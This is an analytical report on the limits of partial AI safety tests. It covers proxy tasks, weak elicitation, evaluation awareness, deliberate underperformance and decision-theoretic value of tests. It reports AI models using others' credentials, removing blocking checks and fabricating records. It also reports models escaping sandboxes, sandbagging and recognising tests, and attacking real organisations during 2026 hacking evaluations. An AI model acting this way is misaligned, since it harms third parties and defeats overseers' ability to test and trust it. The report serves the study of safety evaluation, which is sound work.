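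Developers can search for failures they haven't imagined by using tests with no fixed list of questions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. The auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models. These auditors also miss some failures, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the people who wrote the original questions.

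### Proxy tasks

Even on the right pathway, evaluators rarely test the harmful act itself. They don't, for example, ask a model to help release a pathogen. Instead, they use a proxy, a safer or cheaper task that they hope correlates with the real one. A model can pass the proxy test and still be dangerous, or fail it and be harmless.

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is a common proxy for safety. In an example from Anthropic's November post, a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm would score very well but leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. The company recommends that developers count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and that psychologists, biologists and other specialists help decide what a good answer is.

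Developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers, which adds another proxy. Business Standard's account of the post notes that a judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if the answer also contains the harmful information. If the judge makes this mistake at random, the developer needs more trials, but if it always makes the mistake on a certain kind of answer, models that give such answers always pass and belong in s. A model also belongs in s if it saw the test questions in its training data and learned safe answers only to those questions.

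In biology, the usual proxy is a written exam. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documents it reviewed. Epoch AI defends such tests as the only kind that outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time. But building a weapon takes hands-on work, which a written exam doesn't test.

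Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes several steps between passing a knowledge test and making a virus. A model may know obscure facts about viruses and still be unable to work out why an experiment went wrong. Even if it can do that for an expert, a layperson may not know what to ask it, or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. The test he would find convincing is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI help and half with only the internet. He imagines giving each participant $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and about three months.

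In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The primary endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. If the groups were equal in size, that is about four people against five. Models of that period did well on written biology tests, so anyone who treated those scores as a measure of practical help would have expected the AI group to do clearly better.

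The trial is weaker evidence of safety than those two percentages suggest. So few people finished in either group that it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to considerably more than a doubling. Small gains can also compound over several steps. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, people would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three.

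If the written tests in this case erred, they erred towards false alarms. That matters for interpreting s, which only concerns dangerous models that pass. A proxy produces false alarms when it is easier than the real task, and it misses dangerous models when it leaves out some way of succeeding. For example, a test of whether a model can teach a novice by text could miss a model that teaches well by watching the novice's hands through a camera.

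Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with a 2026 model. The closest equivalent is an exercise Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's system card, its published account of the model's tests. In one of the two scenarios, which concerned viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have done the work in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise tested written reports, some by expert teams, so it doesn't show how much a novice would gain at a laboratory bench.

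### Weak elicitation and the argument about upper bounds

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full capability. They may give it better tools, let it try several times, or train it further on the task. A model that fails at a task with little elicitation may succeed with more.

In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of the memory a program has set aside. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then tested the same model with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that with this scaffolding it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

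Righetti gives a slightly different account, in which the score rose from 2% to 71% with both new tools and a change from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two accounts are consistent if, with the original tools, the older model scored 2% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. In that case, the new model explains three percentage points of the rise and the tools explain nearly all the rest.

Barnett and Thiergart argue from cases like this that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they drew out its best performance. Someone may later get a better result with a better prompt, better tools or a little more training. The model may also pick up a missing skill from material in the conversation, so a model that narrowly fails every component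 of a task today could still complete the whole task.

A lower bound helps a developer choose safeguards, because they must at least withstand what the model has already done. But it doesn't show how much more the safeguards need to withstand.

Righetti's essay contains the opposing view, although he wrote it mainly to argue for harder tests. He observes that if an AI fails current tests, "it's probably safe", but if it succeeds, nobody can be sure that it is dangerous. For example, a model that cannot help an expert fix a faulty laboratory protocol probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process.

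The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart mean that a success proves the model can do the tested task, while Righetti means that this ability does not prove the model can cause the harm. Both can be right about a model that passes a virology exam, because it can answer the exam's questions but may still be no use to a terrorist.

Righetti disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about what a model's failure on a test shows. Righetti's inference works when nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless the model could do the easy task. The evaluators must also be at least as good as the attackers at getting results from the model, and the model must perform as well as it can on the test. The case of an amateur attacker with an ordinary account and a few weeks to spare fits these conditions fairly well. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle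 assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators outperform the attackers. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it specifically on dangerous tasks.

Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. A government's experts might also get more out of the model than the evaluators did. If the worry is a model acting on its own, the relevant limit is how much of its own ability it can use, which may be more than any human tester has managed to draw out. In all these cases Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

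Righetti in effect infers that s is small for amateur misuse. If s is 0.1, a clean result could usefully lower the developer's risk estimate from 10% to about 1.1%. Barnett and Thiergart reply that current evaluations are very likely to miss important threats or elicit too little of a model's capability, so without better elicitation, a developer has no grounds for assuming such a low figure.

Companies' tests have sometimes understated what their models can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a test of AI research ability in which Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72. The second figure better reflects how useful the model was in practice, because real users can usually try again. The same essay accepts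 that a Meta model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that the company's tests had not ruled them out.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* proposes that developers go beyond extra attempts and train a special version of each model to be as good as possible at, say, designing a biological weapon, then test that version. According to the essay, only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. If a specially trained version still fails, that is much stronger evidence that amateurs with only the ordinary version would fail too.

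Models are also starting to pass the easy tests. Early in 2025 the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within about a year. He was roughly right about help to novices in biology, which several companies could no longer rule out that year. Developers still argue from inability at higher thresholds. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second, more severe threshold for biological weapons. But Righetti's inference doesn't apply to a model that passes the easy test. Evaluators then have to look for a harder test that the model fails or ask whether the safeguards around it would hold.

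### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Driving examiners can allow for this effect because drivers know they are being examined, but AI evaluators often can't tell which of their results came from a model that had noticed it was being tested.

Researchers have started to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI described an experimental OpenAI training run. As training went on, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such counts are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

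Anthropic now looks inside the model as well. An investigator with tools for reading its internal states reviews transcripts from automated tests of behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. By this measure, according to the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the figures for recent models are:

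| Model | Share of test transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% and 20.6% figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from internal readings and the other from what a model wrote. Within Anthropic's own series, suspicion of being tested has increased. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also expressed it more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

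Nobody has established how much harder it is to test a model that can recognise tests. In a post, cheema complains that the system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Suppose, pessimistically, that the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 43% of trials at random. A harm rate of 1% in real use would then appear as 0.57% in testing. After 300 clean trials, the developer's probability that the model has this harm rate would fall from 10% to about 2%, instead of 0.5%. This is a minor problem that more trials would fix.

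The problem is much worse if a model's ability to recognise a test depends on the subject. A model might miss the signs of a test in ordinary tasks but notice them every time someone has left a tempting password in plain view. The developer would then have no valid trials for password theft, even though the average rate of awareness across all its tests was only 43%. Such a model counts towards s. An average can hide this difference between subjects, so developers would do better to publish the rate of awareness separately for each behaviour they test.

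Anthropic tested whether its models would escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and built more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could only solve by escaping. Help Net Security reports the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside: 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Measured awareness of being tested doesn't on its own explain the lower rates in newer models, because Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, 35% and 36%, while their escape rates differ by a factor of six. However, the awareness scores come from other tests, and the models may have found these scenarios easier or harder to recognise.

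Models that are aware of being tested can also look worse in tests than they are in real use. OpenAI studied models with high rates of what it calls metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about a test and its purpose. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that how a model interprets the test's purpose partly explains the difference. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so a developer could still use the scores to choose between two models, even if the scores gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both.

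More realistic tests should help. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model has to make up the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. Better models detect more of these inconsistencies, so later models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not.

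### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The model normally has to recognise the test, and it must also have a reason to underperform. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers two reasons, according to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test of how well it deceives. Or it may underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to face less monitoring. People could also instruct a model to underperform, so a developer relying on someone else's test results has to trust the people involved as well as the model.

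Sandbagging undermines capability tests more than most other tests, because a poor score is the reassuring result and a model needs no skill to produce one. A model that sandbags consistently belongs in s, since it will fail dangerous tasks convincingly however many it is given.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular kind of task, is a partial remedy. If evaluators reward the model for exploiting known software flaws, they can often make it show an ability it had been holding back. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where humans can supply examples, but not for abilities beyond human ones. Evaluators could not, for example, train a model to reveal a type of flaw that no human has discovered.

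They are similarly doubtful about honeypots, tests in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm unobserved. If a model tries to do harm in such a test, something is wrong with it, but a model that doesn't try may be well-behaved or may have recognised the test.

Developers' safety arguments depend on what their tests can detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as a series of claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists limitations, including that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that evaluation awareness might be more common. The second possibility makes the first harder to dismiss, because the better a model is at noticing tests, the less its failures in them show about what it can do covertly.

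### Changes after the test

The version of a model that evaluators test, and the setting they test it in, can differ from what people later use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to thezvi, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of caution for research ability, but the same may not hold for other behaviours, because training that weakens a model in one respect can change it in others.

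Safeguards can also change after a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that nearly all the requests no longer blocked were harmless. Anthropic may well be right, but a test of the old filters can't confirm it.

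After release, users add tools, connect the model to other systems and find new ways of prompting it. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% without any change to its weights. A developer that tested only the original set-up would have had an accurate result for that set-up, but would have missed the improvements users had already made.

To allow for changes between one model and the next, companies test for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If the precursor is missing, they assume they can safely train a somewhat larger model. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that both appear between one round of tests and the next. Or a third factor, such as a general improvement in reasoning, may produce both at once. More frequent testing helps in the first case. In the second,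 testing earlier models would have given no warning, and a developer that uses its new models internally before testing them may already be exposed to the risk when it discovers the ability.

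## When is a partial test worth running, and when does it do harm?

A test can improve a developer's decision about releasing a model only if some result would change that decision. If the hypothetical developer will release or withhold its model regardless of the biology test's result, even an accurate test can't improve that decision and can be a waste of money. A test that misses many dangerous models can still be worth running if some result would change what the developer does.

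Decision theorists call the improvement that a test brings its value of information:

value of a test = expected loss of the best choice without it − expected loss of the best choices with it

Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Test results sometimes change decisions. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

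### Good's theorem

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, so a higher expected utility is the same thing as a lower expected loss. The proof rests on a simple observation. Someone who sees a test result before choosing can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so they cannot expect to do worse. If at least one possible result would lead them to a better choice, they can expect to do better. In symbols, where e is a result, a is an action and U is utility:

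Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The sum is over all possible results, and each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the expected utility of choosing an action after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing before seeing it.

The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. Gathering the evidence must take no time or money. The decision-maker must update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Running the test must not change anything else, such as which options are available, how well they turn out or what other people do. Even then, the theorem only covers averages, so an unlucky developer can still get a misleading result and regret running the test.

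The expected gain is also calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities, so a developer that overrates its test will expect to benefit from it but may be worse off for running it.

None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers. Their tests cost money, people misread the results, and running a test can alter the model, reassure the public or damage other people's computers.

### A worked example

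Suppose the developer's model has a 10% probability of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, withholding a safe one causes a loss of 5, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 from releasing the model and 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 from withholding it, so the developer should withhold it.

Now suppose a free test is available that wrongly flags 5% of safe models. If the developer releases the model after a pass and withholds it after a flag, then:

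expected loss = 0.10 × (1 − sensitivity) × 100 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 5

The first part is the loss from dangerous models that pass, and the second is the loss from safe models that the test flags.

| Sensitivity | Loss if every pass leads to release | Loss if the developer always withholds | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.225 | 4.5 | 3.275 |
| 60% | 4.225 | 4.5 | 0.275 |
| 50% | 5.225 | 4.5 | 0 |

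The test with 50% sensitivity is worth nothing here because the developer should withhold the model whatever the result. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.5%, but with these losses, the developer should release the model only if the probability is below about 4.8%, the point at which releasing and withholding have the same expected loss.

In this example, a test has value only if its sensitivity exceeds 57.25%. Real tests may well fall short. The test with six gaps described earlier always let through about 47% of dangerous models, so its sensitivity was at most 53% and it would be worthless for this decision.

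The same test can be useful to a developer that starts out less worried. If the probability of danger is only 2%, releasing the model without a test has an expected loss of 2, which is lower than the expected loss from withholding it. The 50% test would reduce the expected loss to 1.245, because a flag would stop a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. With these costs, the test has some value whenever the initial probability is between about 0.5% and 8.7%. Below that range the developer should release the model even after a flag, and above it the developer should withhold the model even after a pass.

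A weak test can also become useful if the developer has more options. Suppose it could release the model with extra safeguards, for a loss of 2 if the model is safe and 20 if it is dangerous. If the prior chance of danger is again 10%, this is the best choice without a test, with an expected loss of 3.8. With the 50% test, the developer should release with safeguards after a pass and withhold the model after a flag, which lowers the expected loss to 2.935. The test is now worth 0.865, all of it from the cases where it flags the model.

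### False assurance

False assurance is more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. If the developer in the original example treats the 50% test as proof of safety and releases every model that passes, its expected loss rises to 5.225 per decision, which is worse than having no test. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would release 50 dangerous models, for a loss of 5,000, and withhold 45 safe ones, for a loss of 225. Withholding all 1,000 would have led to a loss of 4,500.

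The developer can make this mistake without believing that the test is perfect. If the developer believes that the sensitivity is 90%, it will put the probability of danger after a pass at 1.2%, when the true figure is 5.5%. Any believed sensitivity above 57.25% leads to the same wrong release.

Whether this misplaced confidence does harm depends on what the developer would have done without the test. A cautious developer would have withheld the model, so the test raises its expected loss from 4.5 to 5.225. A developer under commercial pressure might have released the model anyway, at an expected loss of 10, and for that developer the same misread test nearly halves the loss. Much of the disagreement about partial tests is about which kind of developer is more common, which is hard to settle because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its tests.

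False assurance can also come from faults in the testing software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, run on two small open models. They had changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as relabelling the answer options, and measured how far the scores moved. On two of the benchmarks, the relabelling never reached the part of the software that scored the models, although a check elsewhere in the software had suggested that almost all the changes were getting through. The scores would have looked stable because the models had seen the same questions twice.

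While repairing this fault, Li and colleagues introduced another that also made the scores look stable, and they noticed it only when they inspected the raw probabilities behind the scores. A different fault had the opposite effect because the software could read only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness and marked the rest as wrong. A single audit of two models can't show how common such faults are, but a regulator who saw only the final scores could not have spotted them.

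### Training to the test

A developer whose model fails a test will usually retrain the model and test it again. Retraining makes the model safer if it removes the underlying problem, but if it removes only the behaviour that the test detects, the model passes and is as dangerous as before.

Suppose the developer uses the test with 60% sensitivity and retrains every flagged model until it passes. Out of 100 models, ten are dangerous; four of these pass the first time, and the test flags the other six. If retraining makes three of the six safe but leaves the other three dangerous and able to pass, the developer releases seven dangerous models. Its expected loss is then 7 per model, compared with 4.5 for withholding everything. Even if retraining is free, the developer does better than withholding everything only if fewer than one in twelve of the dangerous models it retrains are still dangerous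 when they pass.

Developers can guard against this with a held-out test, which they never use in training. In September 2026 Anthropic described one for biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to favour what it is already doing. When the company added training tasks designed to encourage good behaviour, the rate of biased reasoning on the held-out test fell. This is evidence that the training did more than teach the model to pass its training tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in real use, because Anthropic designed both the training and the test and may have overlooked the same situations in each.

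### Safetywashing

A company can also mislead people by publicly presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after this practice, compared scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. A company could report an improvement on such a benchmark with every new model without doing any work on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on measures that don't simply improve as models become more capable.

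A safety gain can be real whatever caused it. For example, a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers to patients. A benchmark that records this improvement is a fair measure of one kind of harm, but the improvement doesn't justify using the score as evidence that the company's safety work is succeeding or that the model is safer overall, because the same gain in capability may make the model more useful to an attacker.

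Ren and colleagues measured the correlation between scores. For safetywashing to do harm, someone must also be misled and act differently as a result, and that part of the argument remains conjecture.

### Less effort and caution elsewhere

Testers have limited time and staff. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* rounds of thousands of simulations that typically have to finish within 48 to 72 hours. On such a schedule, adding one test may mean dropping another.

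In the first example in this report, the hypothetical model carried 25 units of biological risk and 45 of cyber risk. Suppose the developer has time to test for only one of them, and that acting on the results would remove 60% of that risk. Testing for biological risk would lead to a reduction of 15 units, and testing for cyber risk a reduction of 27. Choosing the biology test is better than testing nothing, but it leaves 12 more units of risk than choosing the cyber test. How often developers choose the less useful test is unknown.

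People may also become less careful because a test has reassured them. Economists have debated whether car safety rules have this effect on drivers. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became less careful. The evidence from driving is therefore mixed, and it may not apply to companies that release AI models.

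### The cyber tests that reached real organisations

There is much better evidence that running a test can do direct harm. In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. The incidents fall into three groups, each with a different cause.

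| Who ran the tests | Whose models took part | How the models reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | A configuration fault left access open | Models broke into real organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Anthropic and OpenAI | The institute allowed access deliberately | Models took unauthorised actions outside the simulation |
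| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models got around the controls that isolated them | Models compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's |

The OpenAI case became known first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards when they reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response to the news.

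Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the result of that search. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software it released ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by publication had not noticed anything.

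All of these runs used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that turned out to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. Meta also reported a break-in.

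Google was the last of the four developers to confirm that its models were involved, and did so only in September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped on its own each time, and that the company hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

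Irregular maintains that its customers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Constantin largely accepts this, and concludes that one supplier's mistake mostly explains what had looked like four companies losing control of their models. Critics think this plays down what happened. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Anthropic also says its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account. The companies do agree that the models had internet access they were not supposed to have.

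Anthropic's first search of its records was itself a partial test, and it missed an incident from January 2026. In September Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

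Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. When investigators replayed part of Claude Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

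Break-ins like these belong in the calculation of whether a test is worth running:

net value = value of information − cost of running the test − expected harm from running it

In the worked example, the test with 60% sensitivity was worth 0.275. If running it carried a 1% chance of doing 30 units of damage, the expected harm would be 0.3, which is more than the test is worth, so the developer should not run it. The test with 90% sensitivity would still be well worth running. However, a developer that counts only its own losses may leave this harm out, because it falls on organisations that never agreed to take part.

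Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Developers also switch off filters and monitoring during these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. So the tests that reveal most about a model's abilities often have the fewest protections.

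Much of the risk was avoidable, though. Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits. None of these changes would have made the tests meaningfully less realistic.

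Instructions might not have been enough to keep every model within its limits. The instructions for the UK institute's tests named some systems as off limits but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute told The Record that it had found no harm.

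### Benefits beyond one decision

A test that can't change the current decision may still improve later ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can show a model to be safe, but they list three such benefits. Tests advance the science of AI, including the science of testing. They give society early warning of misuse, job losses and concentrations of power. They also provide shared facts for debates about regulation, which can help build support for new safety requirements.

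An early warning helps only if people understand how serious it is. Before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, its tests had already found milder forms of the same behaviour. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical, and another had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Yet Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

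The failures have since led to better tests. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. These figures may not predict real-world behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, Anthropic can now test before release for a problem that it previously found only after its models had attacked real organisations.

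The UK institute's tests led to a similar comparison. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The institute also found that other models carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations.

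Outsiders get these benefits only if testers publish enough detail. Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 run and agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. The UK institute published the number of incidents, the models involved and when it detected them. Irregular gave no total, and Woodward complained to The Record that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's account. Google stayed silent about its incidents for months. If it had announced them in the summer, other developers and regulators could have taken them into account sooner.

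### When a partial test is worth its cost

Before running a test, a developer should be able to name a result that would change what it does. For a choice between releasing a model and withholding it, the developer can check this with two comparisons. A pass justifies release if:

prior odds × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-flag rate) < cost of withholding a safe model ÷ cost of releasing a dangerous one

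A flag justifies withholding the model if:

prior odds × sensitivity ÷ false-flag rate > cost of withholding a safe model ÷ cost of releasing a dangerous one

The test can improve the decision only if both are true. Otherwise the developer should make the same choice whatever the result.

If half of all dangerous models would always pass the developer's 300 biology questions, and the test catches 95% of the other half, its overall sensitivity is 47.5%. With the costs in the worked example and a false-flag rate of 5%, a pass would not justify release. Adding questions wouldn't change that, because sensitivity could never exceed 50%. The developer would have to change the test so that fewer than about 40% of dangerous models always pass.

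The developer also needs some evidence for the sensitivity it assumes, ideally from running the test on models known to be dangerous. Without that evidence, it can still add precautions when the test flags a model and drop none when a model passes. In the example with extra safeguards, this rule provided the full benefit of the test. It can lead the developer to withhold some safe models, but it protects against false assurance.

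If the test could affect people outside the company, the developer has to contain it and be able to trace what went wrong if containment fails. A commentary in SC Media argues that buyers of such tests should get a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the rules on internet access and the safeguards in force. The evaluator should also have to tell every affected customer when it finds a serious fault, even during somebody else's test. These measures wouldn't prevent a first break-in, but they would help companies find out quickly whether the same fault had affected them.

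Such records will matter more as developers hand over more of their testing to outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with these evaluators, but that questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An outside evaluator may notice problems that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, but its test environment can be as faulty as the developer's.

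Finally, a developer should ask whether a safer version of the test would lead to the same decision. If a model already shows enough skill on a closed network to require the strictest safeguards, repeating the test with live internet access would put other people's systems at risk without changing which safeguards the developer needs.

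## How do several partial safeguards combine?

A filter that stops 90% of the attacks it faces can remove most of a model's risk or almost none of it, depending on the other safeguards in place. A developer therefore has to judge safeguards as a set, considering which ones block the same pathway to harm, which block different pathways, and how often they fail together.

### Same pathway or different pathways

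Suppose a model carries 10 units of risk. Six are on pathway A, where an amateur asks the model for help with a weapon. The other four are on pathway B, where a thief steals the model's weights and runs it without filters. An input filter that stops 90% of the harm on pathway A leaves 0.6 units there. It doesn't reduce the risk on pathway B, so the total falls to 4.6.

The developer could now add an output filter to pathway A that also stops 90%. If the two filters fail independently, 0.06 units remain on A and the total is 4.06. Or it could improve its computer security enough to stop half of all thefts, which would reduce the total to 2.6. The security measure is much less effective than the filter, but it removes nearly four times as much risk because nothing else protects pathway B.

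| Safeguards in place | Risk on A | Risk on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Input filter (90%) | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Input and output filters (90% each) | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 |
| Input filter (90%) and better security (50%) | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |

On a single pathway, harm gets through only if every safeguard fails, so independent failure probabilities multiply. Separate pathways add up, because any one of them is enough to cause harm:

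residual risk = sum over all pathways of (risk without safeguards × failure probability of each safeguard on that pathway)

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies both rules to accidents at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. He adds up the expected severity of all the ways a fault could develop, but multiplies the failure probabilities of protective barriers only within a single sequence of events.

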